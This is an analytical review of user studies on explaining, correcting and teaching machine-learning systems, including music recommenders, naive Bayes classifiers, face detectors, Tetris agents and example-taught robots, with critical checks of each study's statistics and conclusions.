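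Neither group's mean score changed significantly over the five days. The untaught group had plenty of chances to try out the controls, but on day 5 it still scored below the group that a researcher had taught for an extra 15 minutes. Practice also seems to have made the untaught listeners more confident. On day 1, they rated their confidence in their account of the recommender at 4.5 out of 7, against 5.6 in the taught group (p = 0.015). By day 5, the ratings were 5.25 for the untaught group and 5.3 for the taught group. The researchers conclude that the untaught listeners had convinced themselves they were right.

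This suggests, but doesn't prove, that practice alone did not improve understanding. A six-question quiz can easily miss a modest improvement, and people who see the same questions again may just repeat their earlier answers. The mean stayed steady, but some participants' scores rose while others' fell. Participants used AuPair as they liked, so some may have mostly listened and hardly touched the controls.

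The study also had no yoked observers, so we don't know whether people who only listened would have scored lower on day 5 than those who steered the stations. If they had, steering would have had some benefit even though the trainers' scores stayed flat. *Tell me more?* also cites earlier work on gesture recognition in which repeated use did teach people the most salient aspects of the system. People training a gesture recogniser can test it at once by repeating the gesture, whereas AuPair's listeners had to judge from a few songs whether a change had worked.

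### Did better understanding make listeners more satisfied?

The researchers also tested whether participants whose scores improved more from day 1 to day 5 were more satisfied with the playlists. They describe this link as significant in the abstract but marginal in the detailed results (p = 0.053), and it accounts for only 6% of the variation in satisfaction. Participants who improved more were also more likely to say that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort (p = 0.041). But neither the participants who understood AuPair best on day 5 nor the taught group were significantly more satisfied than the others.

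Satisfaction was associated with the change in people's understanding but not with their final level. This is odd, because if knowing how AuPair works helps people steer it, those who know most should get the best stations, whenever they learned it. The change in score also depends on where a person started, so part of the link may come from people who were confused on day 1, expected little and were pleasantly surprised.

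Even if the link is real, the cause could run in either direction. Listeners who understood more may have chosen better terms, but those who got good stations early by chance may have found it easier to see which of their changes had worked. The researchers considered whether adjusting AuPair had improved people's mental models. In the taught group, people who made more adjustments and checks did improve more (r = 0.39, p = 0.031), but the untaught group showed no such correlation (r = 0.01). They took this as evidence against learning by practice, because practice should have helped both groups.

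It could equally mean that practice helps people who already have the right concepts. A listener who knows about tf-idf can try "Merseybeat" after "oldies" and learn something from the difference, while one who doesn't may notice only that the songs are different. The researchers similarly suggest that listeners with fairly sound models refined them through use. But the evidence that the groups differ is weak, because comparing the two correlations directly gives a p-value of about 0.13.

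### Sound explanations and complete explanations

The AuPair listeners who were taught about the system learned from a person with slides. Most products have to rely on written explanations, and their designers must decide how much to include and how far to simplify it. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied an explanation's soundness (whether its content is true) separately from its completeness (how much of the system it covers).

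They built a new music recommender that worked in two stages. It first searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose tastes were most like the participant's, and took its artists from their favourites. Then 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about features such as tempo and loudness, voted on whether the participant would like each song. Seventeen people listened to up to eight recommendations, with explanations on paper, and said after each song why they thought the system had chosen it. They could not correct the recommender. The four groups received different explanations:

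| Explanation | Reason given for each song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole method | System's certainty about each song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Complete but unsound | A single feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

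The researchers scored each person from 0 to 10, based on how many correct statements they made about the recommender minus how many incorrect ones. People with the sound and complete explanation had three of the four highest scores. In the final questionnaire, only they correctly described how the system selected songs. People with the sound but incomplete explanation had some of the lowest scores, although they saw the same reasons for each song. People with the complete but unsound explanation had the second-highest average score, but also gave the three lowest ratings of trust. One of them couldn't see why the system kept mentioning loudness and ignored everything else.

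Kulesza and colleagues conclude that an explanation's completeness matters more than its soundness. Each group had only four or five people, so this is more a hypothesis than a result. Participants could also consult the sheets while they talked about a song, so those with fuller explanations had more correct statements to repeat. The study didn't test whether participants could predict the recommender's behaviour, and the tank experiment by Anderson and colleagues showed that people who describe an agent well may still predict it badly.

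In this study, people with better mental models were slightly less satisfied with the recommendations, the reverse of the pattern with AuPair. They had no way to act on what they knew, so understanding the recommender could help them see what was wrong with a playlist but not fix it.

Every participant at some point assumed the recommender had information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though all had a full list of the features it used. One had read that list several times and still asked whether the recommender used lyrics. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) found in interviews that people still read more into explanations than they contain, and in response introduced a conversational tool that shows users what an explanation covers and directs them to another if their question falls outside it.

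*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that in some of the datasets it reviews, people understood the model less when explanations were more correct, possibly because those explanations were also more complex. That would fit the music study, where people with the soundest song explanations had more unanswered questions. The paper also notes that most research on correct and incorrect explanations has measured trust, or the accuracy of a person and an AI working together, rather than whether people understand the model.

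Some extra information does seem to help. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output, for example that the system would have rejected a song if its tempo had been 150 beats per minute. An interval version gives a range, such as any tempo above 140, which reveals more of the rule. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), interval explanations significantly improved people's understanding of a model compared with no explanation, but single-value explanations did not.

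### Correcting the reasons a classifier gives

In *explanatory debugging*, the user reads the reasons for a prediction and corrects them, so explanation becomes part of the training loop. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) proposed the idea, and *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) set out its principles and tested the approach. Explanations should be sound and complete without overwhelming the user. Users should be able to act on them and undo any change, and the system should always honour a correction and show its effect, however small.

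Their program, EluciDebug, looks like an email client and sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which combines the size of each folder with the words in the message:

$$P(c \mid d) \propto P(c)\prod_{w} P(w \mid c)^{f_w}, \qquad P(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

$P(c)$ is the share of training messages in folder $c$, and $f_w$ is how often word $w$ appears in the new message $d$. $F_{wc}$ is how often $w$ appears in the folder's training messages, and $p_{wc}$ is an extra count, normally 1, that stops an unseen word from giving a probability of zero.

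Suppose the classifier knows ten words, which occur a total of 20 times in each folder, and the two folders hold equal numbers of messages. "Stanley", as in hockey's Stanley Cup, appears three times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is (1 + 3)/(10 + 20), or 4/30, for hockey and 1/30 for baseball, so a message that contains "Stanley" once and no other known word is 80% likely to be about hockey. EluciDebug shows each word's two probabilities as bars. If the user drags the hockey bar for "stanley" upwards, the software might raise $p$ from 1 to 5. The hockey probability then becomes 8/34, and the message is 88% likely to be about hockey.

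Folder size can matter as much as the words. If the baseball folder held four times as many messages as the hockey folder and the original word probabilities stayed the same, the classifier would rate both folders equally likely for that same message. EluciDebug explains each prediction with a cloud of words above a bar chart of the folder sizes. Users can also add and remove words, or label whole messages in the ordinary way.

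### Checking the 52% gain

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Forty of them used EluciDebug for 30 minutes, and the other 37 spent the same time using a version that gave no explanations and only let them label messages. The classifier started with ten labelled messages and another 1,185 unlabelled ones.

Afterwards, participants received three training messages about swimming and tennis, and had to predict how the classifier would sort 12 new ones and explain why. The researchers graded only the explanations, giving each up to two points, because the predictions could have been guesses.

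| What determined the classifier's choice | Maximum | Labels only | EluciDebug | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious word | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 0.345 |
| A word with no obvious link to the topic | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 | < 0.001 |
| The sizes of the folders | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.099 |
| Total | 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 | < 0.001 |

The reported 52% gain in understanding comes from comparing totals of 15.8 and 10.4. The labels-only group's three parts add up to 10.1 rather than 10.4, a gap that rounding can't explain, but using the sums of the parts would only raise the gain to about 57%.

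The gain is much narrower than "understanding" suggests. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from words with no obvious link to the topic, and most people in both groups answered every question about folder size incorrectly. During the test, the EluciDebug group also had a sheet of important words, similar to the program's display, while the other group had to work the words out from the three messages. The score therefore partly measures whether people could read the sheet. Using it did take a real insight, that the classifier would use a word whatever it meant, but the difference might well have been smaller without the sheet.

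The experiment shows that trainers learn more when they also see explanations and can correct them. It doesn't compare training with watching, because every participant was a trainer. It also doesn't show whether seeing the explanations or correcting them helped, because the researchers added both at once. A third group that saw the explanations but could only label messages would have shown whether correcting explanations teaches people anything that reading them doesn't.

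The experiment also shows that people can teach a classifier well while understanding it poorly. The labels-only group understood less than the EluciDebug group but supplied better training data, because they labelled 182 messages each on average, against 47 in the EluciDebug group. Kulesza and colleagues measured the classifiers by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of a topic's messages and seldom files others with them. With the limited word lists that participants worked with, the EluciDebug group's classifiers scored higher (0.85 against 0.77). But the labels-only group's classifiers scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87, when the researchers retrained both groups' classifiers on every word in the labelled messages.

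Across all 77 participants, those with higher mental-model scores tended to have more accurate classifiers (ρ = 0.28, p = 0.013). The EluciDebug group did better on both measures, which alone could produce this correlation, so it doesn't show that understanding improved anyone's training.

### Later experiments with explanation and correction

*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) calls explanatory debugging the first framework to use explanations explicitly in interactive machine learning. It distinguishes between the understanding and the control that explanations give users. Many later experiments tested one without the other, or gave users control over a single prediction but left the model unchanged.

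Interactive explanations can help people understand a model even without retraining. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of work on language-processing systems, cites a 2019 experiment in which people understood a model better with interactive explanations than with static ones, although it took them longer. The survey also reports that showing a model's inner workings improved understanding further, but the added mental effort could make people doubt their understanding.

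*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024) let people direct an image classifier to particular parts of a bird photograph. They could watch its prediction and explanation change, then had to decide whether its original answer was right. As the paper's full title says, this did not always improve the combined accuracy of person and classifier. Combined accuracy does not directly measure what people learned about the classifier, because someone could learn a lot about it from such trials and still be unable to tell a summer tanager from a cardinal.

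*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) comes closer to measuring what people learn. The study used concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then derive the answer from them. Users can change a concept and see how the answer changes. Participants made fewer changes as the session went on and eventually remembered the concepts better. The researchers interpret this as a sign that participants had built a mental model.

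Participants would also make fewer changes if they lost interest. But the researchers point out that lay participants kept intervening more often when the model got the concepts wrong, which shows they were still paying attention. Even so, someone can notice a wrong concept without knowing how it affects the answer. Participants also said they gave the model's predictions little weight, so they may have been relying on their own judgement.

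An experiment that separates explanation from correction needs at least one group that corrects only the classifier's decisions and another that also corrects its reasons. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) has both, plus a group that gives no feedback, but its classifier's learning was simulated.

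## Correcting a classifier and judging its accuracy

Simulated learning helps experimenters because every participant sees the same outputs, whatever feedback they give. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) used it in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* to test whether correcting a classifier changes how accurate people think it is.

### A face detector that ignored its corrections

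The researchers simulated a system that finds human faces in photographs and draws a box around each one. They placed the boxes by hand, deliberately putting some on things that weren't faces and leaving some faces without one. The 153 participants, all recruited online, each reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs. One group corrected every mistake by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds, and a 45-second pause after each round made this more believable. The other group only said whether each photograph was marked correctly, and expected the answers to go to the researchers afterwards.

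In each group, the detector's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others and stayed at 80% for the rest. Everyone saw 18 mistakes in total. Participants estimated the detector's accuracy after each round, and at the end they rated three statements about trust on a seven-point scale.

Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust the detector more if it improved after their corrections and less if it didn't. Instead, people who made corrections gave lower estimates of its accuracy (F(1,147) = 6.99, p < 0.01) and trusted it less (F(1,147) = 7.61, p < 0.01), and the researchers found no sign that this depended on whether the detector was improving. Both effects were small. Generalised eta squared (η²), roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a condition accounts for, was 0.035 for accuracy and 0.049 for trust. Participants did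 notice the trend, since their ratings of how the detector had changed closely followed the actual change (η² = 0.405).

The people who only said "right" or "wrong" were close to yoked observers, because they saw the same boxes as the people who corrected the boxes. But the corrections had no effect on the detector, so the experiment isolates the act of correcting. It leaves out seeing how an agent responds to corrections, which seems to be the part of training most likely to teach people about the agent.

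The measures also leave some doubt about what changed. The test compares the two groups' estimates with each other, and the lower estimate is less accurate only if the higher one was not too high. One of the three trust statements, "It is easy to follow what the system does", is about understanding. Because the researchers combined the three answers, the trust score doesn't show whether correcting the detector made people feel they understood it less.

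### Separating the corrections from the promise of an update

The people who drew boxes in 2020 also believed the detector was learning from them, so either the drawing or the belief could have lowered their opinion of it. The first experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, published by the same three researchers in July 2026, separates the two. The detector's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. Some participants drew boxes and others only judged them, and in each group some believed the detector was updating and some did not. The researchers analysed data from 107 people, but two of the four combinations reuse data from 2020, so the experiment is only partly a new test.

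Believing that the detector was updating did not significantly affect estimates of its accuracy (F(1,103) = 0.17, p = 0.676). That belief was only moderate, though, as people who had heard that the detector was learning gave an average of 4.71 out of 7 when asked whether it used their feedback correctly.

This result seems at odds with Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), who found in seven studies that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume algorithms can't learn from mistakes, and that highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn reduces this avoidance. The users of the face detector heard that it could learn, then watched it make as many mistakes as before. Perhaps telling people that an algorithm can learn helps only until they see it fail to improve.

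The evidence on drawing boxes is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. In the results, the type of feedback had no significant effect on trust or on the round-by-round estimates of accuracy. For the estimates, the researchers report F(1,103) = 3.71 and p = 0.050, but that F gives a p-value of about 0.057. The only significant difference was on a final question about how the detector had changed, which people who drew boxes answered more negatively (F(1,103) = 3.95, p < 0.05, η² = 0.037). In the 2020 experiment, the groups differed in trust and estimated accuracy but not on that question. Both experiments therefore link correcting the detector to a harsher view of it, but none of the three measures showed the effect in both, even though half the conditions were carried over.

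### Choosing words instead of drawing boxes

The other two experiments replaced the photographs with passages from history and computer science textbooks. A naive Bayes classifier, the same kind as in EluciDebug, decided which subject each passage came from and displayed the five words that had most influenced its decision. One group gave no feedback that they expected to change the classifier. A second corrected the subject and rated how relevant the five words were. A third did the same and also chose a better list of words. Participants in the last two groups believed that the classifier was updating between rounds, but it never changed and was right 80% of the time in every round.

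| | Faces in photographs | Textbook passages, fixed order | Textbook passages, varied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 computing students |
| Items per round | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Effect of type of feedback on estimated accuracy | p = 0.050 as reported | p = 0.389 | p = 0.422 |
| Effect of type of feedback on trust | Not significant | p = 0.431 | p = 0.226 |
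| Estimates from first round to last | Fell (η² = 0.022) | Rose (η² = 0.166) | Rose (η² = 0.045) |

Feedback made no significant difference in either text experiment, whether people corrected the subject or the words. But estimates drifted down in the photograph experiment and up in both text experiments, whatever kind of feedback people gave.

The classifier's mistakes followed patterns that a user could have learned. The researchers had reversed the meaning of three words, so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as signs of history. They had also trained the classifier on only the first 70% of each textbook, so it had never seen words that appeared only in later chapters. A user who understood this could have predicted that a passage full of the word "hardware" might be misclassified. People who edited the word lists had a good chance to notice, because they had to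 decide whether "hardware" belonged there. The researchers did not ask for such predictions, so choosing words may have taught people something that an overall estimate of accuracy could not show.

### Why the drifts are errors

The detector was right 80% of the time in each round, so a person who estimates 85% for the first round and 75% for the last is off by five points in each. They also believe in a decline that never happened, so their mental model of how the system behaves over time is wrong. Believing in an improvement that never happened is the same kind of error and may do more harm, because a user who thinks the classifier is learning from them will take the improvement as proof that their corrections work and may stop checking its answers.

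Even so, a drift can bring an estimate closer to the truth. Someone who puts the text classifier's accuracy at 60% after the first round and 75% after the last ends up with a better idea of it, even if they wrongly believe the classifier has improved. They may not believe that, because the questions differed between the tasks. The researchers asked how accurate the photograph detector had been in the round just finished, but for the text classifier they asked how likely it was to get a passage right. A careful person might answer the second question from everything seen so far, so a sceptic who slowly moved towards 80% would give rising estimates without thinking that the classifier had changed. The researchers report no separate question about change in the text experiments that could settle this, so the falling estimates for the photographs are better evidence of a mistaken mental model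 than the rising estimates for the passages.

The order of the items probably explains some of the rise. The effect of the round was almost four times as large when all participants read the passages in the same order as when the order varied, although the two groups also came from different populations. The researchers report no such comparison for the photographs, where a few glaring mistakes in the last round could have produced the fall.

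### Subjective tasks or memorable mistakes

The researchers think the tasks gave different results because one is objective and the other partly subjective. A face is either in the box or not, so giving feedback means fixing a faulty system's errors. People disagree about which five words best identify a history passage, so users choosing them can feel they are teaching the system to think as they do. On this account, users come to see the system's mistakes as failures in the face task and as differences of opinion in the word task.

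This fits some of the results, but the experiments can't establish it. As the 2026 researchers acknowledge, they never varied subjectivity within an experiment, and the text classifier explained its answers while the face detector did not. They suggest that seeing the five words may have made users more accepting of the classifier's reasoning. *No Explainability without Accountability*, by Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, studied how explanations affect people's view of a model with and without the chance to give feedback, and warns that explanations can encourage over-reliance or undermine trust.

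The account also doesn't fit well with what people were estimating. Each passage came from one subject or the other, so the classifier's accuracy was as objective as the face detector's. What feedback means to the person giving it also can't explain the drift among people who gave no feedback that they expected the classifier to use. Finally, the researchers did not directly test whether the tasks differed, and a result near the threshold of significance for the photographs and clearly non-significant ones for the passages don't show a significant difference between them.

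In 2020, Honeycutt and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that people remember the mistakes they have to fix. Suppose a user spends 4 seconds on each of the 24 photographs the detector got right in a round and 20 seconds on each of the 6 it got wrong. The mistakes are 20% of the photographs but take 120 of the 216 seconds, or 56% of the user's time. A user who judges the detector partly by how they spent their time will underrate it. This bias doesn't arise when users only click "right" or "wrong", because they spend about as long on each photograph either way.

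Mistakes that people remember may also reduce their trust in an algorithm more than in a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

The same explanation could account for the text results without invoking subjectivity. People who chose words could edit the list for correctly classified passages as well as for wrong ones, which would have spread their effort more evenly. Correcting the subject took little effort because there were only two to choose from. An experimenter could separate the explanations by keeping the faces but making users redraw every box, including the correct ones. If the extra attention to mistakes explains the gap between users who draw and those who only judge, that gap should shrink, even though the task would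 be as objective as before.

Overlooked mistakes might also have affected people's estimates. Most people can spot a missing box at a glance, but checking a textbook passage requires reading it, and they may read less carefully as they get tired. Each round of passages contained 3 mistakes in 15, so a reader who missed one would have seen 13 apparently correct answers and could reasonably have estimated the classifier's accuracy at 87% instead of 80%. The researchers excluded people who caught fewer than three-quarters of the mistakes, but someone could still miss two of the nine and be included. If people missed more mistakes as they went on, that alone would have raised their estimates.

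### People use a model more readily when they can change its answers

A different line of research finds that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can correct it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants earned more money for more accurate predictions. Instead of making their own predictions, they could rely on a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

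In the first study, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, 71% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, and still 68% when they could adjust each one by up to only 2.

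In both studies, people chose before they had made or adjusted any predictions, so they could not have learned anything about the model by changing its answers. The offer of control was enough to influence their choice. Their adjustments also did not change the model, so they were not trainers as this report uses the term.

The third study, with 818 people, tested what happens after people have used the model. In the first round, some had to accept its predictions and others could adjust them. Everyone then saw how far off the predictions had been and chose a method for a second round. Of those who could adjust the predictions in the first round, 30% chose to use the model unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of the rest. At the end, those who had been able to adjust also judged the model's error more favourably relative to their own (p < 0.001). The better rating was justified, because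 people who relied on their own judgement in the second round were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, while those who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2.

This is the best evidence in the study that giving input can improve people's view of a model's accuracy, but it has a simpler explanation. The people who had to accept the predictions made none of their own in the first round, so they received no feedback on how badly they might do. Dietvorst and colleagues mention this as a possible reason that group preferred its own judgement. Being able to adjust predictions also made no notable difference to performance estimates in the first two studies.

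Later studies mostly confirm that control makes people more willing to use a model, although they don't show that it helps them understand it:

- Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict bicycle rentals. Being able to adjust the model's predictions raised the share who chose it from 51.1% to 73.9% (p = 0.003). Graphs of how the model used each factor, such as temperature, made no significant difference (63.9% against 60.2%, p = 0.724), but the researchers didn't check whether anyone had studied the graphs.
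- Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that the chance to monitor and adjust recommendations raised people's preference for an algorithm over another person by 7 percentage points. But the 292 participants were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, and the final decisions became less accurate overall.
- Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, came closer to training by letting people influence how the model was built. Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but changing its inputs did not. The study only partly reproduced the earlier effect of adjusting predictions.

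Sele and Chugunova's result is the hardest to reconcile with the hope that users will learn a model's weaknesses by supervising it. People can correct a model usefully only if they know which of its answers are wrong, and participants did not learn this from being allowed to intervene.

These experiments also cast doubt on the distinction between objective and subjective tasks. The 2026 paper counts the work of Dietvorst and colleagues among studies with more subjective outputs, yet a student's rank on a test is a fact. The results may differ because people adjusting a forecast can't see the correct rank, so they can believe they have improved the prediction. A face detector's box on a lamp post is obviously wrong, and deleting it feels like a chore. The forecasters could also earn money from a better prediction, while the people who corrected the face detector had no use for its output.

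### A Tetris agent of one's own

In the next experiment, participants did train a real agent. Dalangin, Gordon and Roy (2024), in *Positive Interactions With Intelligent Technology Through Psychological Ownership*, had people teach TAMER to play Tetris. Each participant had up to 20 minutes and could watch the agent play on its own at any time. They trained one agent on the ordinary game and another on a version in which blocks had to line up in columns instead of rows. The analysis covers 355 people for the first version and 349 for the second.

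*Psychological ownership* is people's feeling that something is "mine", whether or not they legally own it. According to the theory, the feeling grows as people control a thing, get to know it closely and invest themselves in it. Dalangin and colleagues expected training an agent to involve all three, and so to make people more satisfied with it. They had prepared the agent so that trainers only had to set its last 47 numbers, and most trainers would end up with a reasonable player unless they did something extreme.

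The researchers measured the gain in trust by asking people beforehand how trustworthy they found AI and afterwards how trustworthy they found their own agent, then subtracting the first answer from the second. The gain correlated with how satisfied people were with their agent's final performance (r = 0.50 for the ordinary game and 0.66 for the column version), but did not correlate significantly with the agent's score over 1,000 new pieces. The abstract describes the satisfaction as "during the training process", but the question asked about final performance.

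The lack of a link between trust and score is not very surprising. The researchers had designed the agents to play at a similar level, and if scores hardly differ, trainers have little reason to trust one agent more than another. Trust was lower overall in the column version, for which the agent's ready-made features were less suitable. Trainers may therefore have noticed a large difference between the two games even if they missed small ones between agents.

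People who preferred their own agent to a pre-trained one had gained more trust than those who preferred the pre-trained one. In the ordinary game, trust rose by an average of 1.24 points in the first group and 0.53 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the column version, it rose by 0.70 in the first group and fell by 0.41 in the second. Dalangin and colleagues used this preference as their only measure of ownership, but someone who trusts their own agent more could choose it for that reason alone, whether or not they feel it is theirs.

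The study also can't show that training raised trust. The researchers acknowledge that they had no group that used an agent without training it. The questions before and after training were also about different things. A person who finds AI in general rather untrustworthy may still trust a program to stack blocks, and would show a gain in trust without having trained anything. The theory includes close knowledge of the thing one owns, but the researchers did not test what the trainers knew.

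### How trust can rise while the estimate gets worse

Honeycutt and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues in which people's estimates of a system's accuracy affected how much they trusted it, and they treat such estimates as an indirect measure of trust. But whether people rely on a system also depends on what they expect they can do about its mistakes.

Suppose a model gets 20 cases in 100 wrong. A user believes it gets 30 wrong and that they would get 25 wrong alone, so they refuse to use it. If the user can change its answers and expects to catch half of the mistakes, they expect only 15 errors and will gladly use it. They now rely on the model more, but they still think it is worse than it is. Fixing its mistakes by hand might even raise their estimate from 30 errors to 34. They would then expect 17 errors after their corrections, still fewer than the 25 they expect to make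 alone.

The user may be just as wrong about their own corrections. If they fix 2 of the model's 20 mistakes but spoil 5 correct answers, they end up with 23 errors, which is worse than the model alone but better than the 25 they would have made without it. Dietvorst and colleagues defend adjustable models because many people would otherwise reject the model and do worse.

Ownership could also separate trust from accuracy. A trainer who likes an agent because they made it may forgive its mistakes or not look for them. Their trust then depends on their relationship with the agent, so it can grow while their estimate of its accuracy stays the same or gets worse.

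An experimenter can't tell from a single question about trust whether a user knows the model well, is counting on their own corrections, or simply likes it. The experimenter would need to ask how many mistakes the model makes, how many will remain after the user has corrected it, and which cases it will get wrong. The user in the example would answer 30 and 15 to the first two questions, but the true figures are 20 and 23.

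## Teaching by example with RiddleBot and AI2T

People who correct a classifier can often see which of its answers are wrong, but people who teach by example also have to work out what the learner took from each example. A robot taught the word "cup" with three red cups may learn to fetch anything red. A teacher who knows how the robot generalises can prevent this by also showing it a blue cup, and a red plate as something that is not a cup. Experiments with a puzzle robot, a program that learns arithmetic and a classifier that learns maps give some idea of whether people gain this knowledge by teaching.

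### What the teacher meant and what RiddleBot learned

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to measure the gap between what a teacher intends to teach and what a robot learns. Their virtual robot, RiddleBot, learns the concepts behind a puzzle called Superdoku from examples, each a set of three tokens with shapes and colours. Teachers also describe in their own words what they are trying to teach, and a large language model identifies the concepts they mean. The software compares these with the concepts RiddleBot has learned, calculates a Mental Model Mismatch score and gives the teacher feedback based on it.

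Suppose a teacher intends to teach shapes and colours, but the examples teach only colours, perhaps because every token was a circle. Richter and colleagues give this case a score of 0.5, which makes sense because RiddleBot has missed one of the two intended concepts. However, their printed formula can't produce that number. Its denominator counts only the concepts RiddleBot has learned. There is just one of these, and a count of concepts divided by one is always a whole number. Dividing by the number of intended concepts gives the reported result:

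$$\frac{\text{intended concepts not learned}}{\text{all intended concepts}} = \frac{1}{2} = 0.5$$

This may be a misprint, but it could be corrected in more than one way. The formula could instead divide the number of concepts on only one of the two lists by the number on either list. That also gives 0.5 here, but the two versions differ when the robot learns something extra, as with the red cups. If a teacher intends to teach only colours and RiddleBot learns colours and shapes, the version above gives 0, while the alternative gives 0.5, so the teacher can see that RiddleBot learned something unintended. The printed denominator also leaves the score undefined at the start of teaching, when RiddleBot has learned nothing.

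With either repair, the score compares the teacher's intention with the result, not the teacher's mental model with how the robot actually works. The teacher in the example could reduce the score to zero by saying that they now intend to teach only colours, not shapes, even though neither they nor RiddleBot had learned anything new.

### Higher scores without a better grasp of the robot

Richter and colleagues split 150 people into three groups and had them teach RiddleBot. The mean score was 10.52 for the group that received feedback based on the mismatch between intention and learning, 9.54 for the group that received feedback on the robot's performance, and 8.88 for the control group, which received no feedback (the discussion section gives this last figure as 8.98).

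The researchers conclude that mismatch feedback significantly outperformed both alternatives, but the evidence that it beat performance feedback is weak. The result, t(98) = 1.66, is right at the 5% threshold for a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, and its 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to just over two points. The lead over the control group is larger, at 1.64 points, but about two-fifths of that could come from getting any feedback at all, since the performance group scored 0.66 points higher than the control group.

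In a three-page account of the study, *Reducing Mental Model Mismatch with Intention-Based Feedback in Human-Robot Teaching*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2024) also suggest that the method improves people's understanding of how the robot learns. The participants' ratings don't support this. Self-rated understanding was no better in the mismatch group, where it averaged 2.06, than in the other two, where it averaged 2.24 and 2.28.

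Those ratings don't prove that the feedback taught people nothing, either. A teacher who is repeatedly told that the robot has misunderstood may become less confident while forming a more accurate mental model. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed users of a robot week by week and treated accuracy and self-rated understanding as separate measures because they expected the two to diverge.

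Mismatch feedback can improve teaching without improving understanding because it points out gaps that teachers would otherwise have to find themselves. If it shows that RiddleBot has not learned shapes, the teacher can add a set with different shapes and get a better score without knowing why the earlier sets failed. To test whether the teachers had learned something, the researchers could have turned off the feedback, given them a new puzzle and asked them before each example what RiddleBot would learn from it.

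### How AI2T learns arithmetic from its author

AI2T (pronounced "AI tutee") is a program for creating intelligent tutoring systems, which check each step of a pupil's work and suggest the next one if the pupil gets stuck. Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger (2024), in *AI2T*, cite an estimate that one hour of such teaching can take 200 to 300 hours to program. With AI2T, the user instead solves a few problems on screen, then marks each step AI2T proposes on new problems as right or wrong. A typical session might include 5 minutes of demonstrations and 15 to 25 minutes of marking.

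Suppose the author adds 8 and 6 in one column of a long addition and writes 4 below them. AI2T searches a small library of arithmetic functions for formulas that produce 4 from numbers on the screen. "Add the 8 and the 6 and keep the last digit" is one, but the search may find many others, sometimes thousands. The author can narrow them down by clicking the 8 and the 6, or by describing the formula in words. This usually leaves only one formula.

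Besides the formula, AI2T has to learn where on the screen to find the numbers and put the result, when a step is appropriate, and how the steps combine into a procedure. It usually learns the formula and the positions from one or two examples. Learning when to apply a step takes longer, because AI2T needs examples of when not to. In long addition, for instance, it must learn to carry a 1 only from columns that add up to ten or more. At first it allows only the sequence of steps the author demonstrated, and it relaxes this restriction when steps are done in another order.

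A tutor has to recognise every correct way of working, as well as find the right answer. Weitekamp and colleagues measure this as *completeness*, the share of situations in a large set of new problems in which the agent allows every correct next step and no incorrect one. If pupils may write the carried 1 before or after the digit below the line, an agent that accepts only one order can solve every problem and still score below 100%.

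### How AI2T estimates its certainty

AI2T displays a certainty score beside each proposed step, from −100% (surely wrong) to 100% (surely right). The score comes from STAND, the algorithm that learns when each step applies. Weitekamp and colleagues call the agent "self-aware", meaning that it can estimate how well it has learned.

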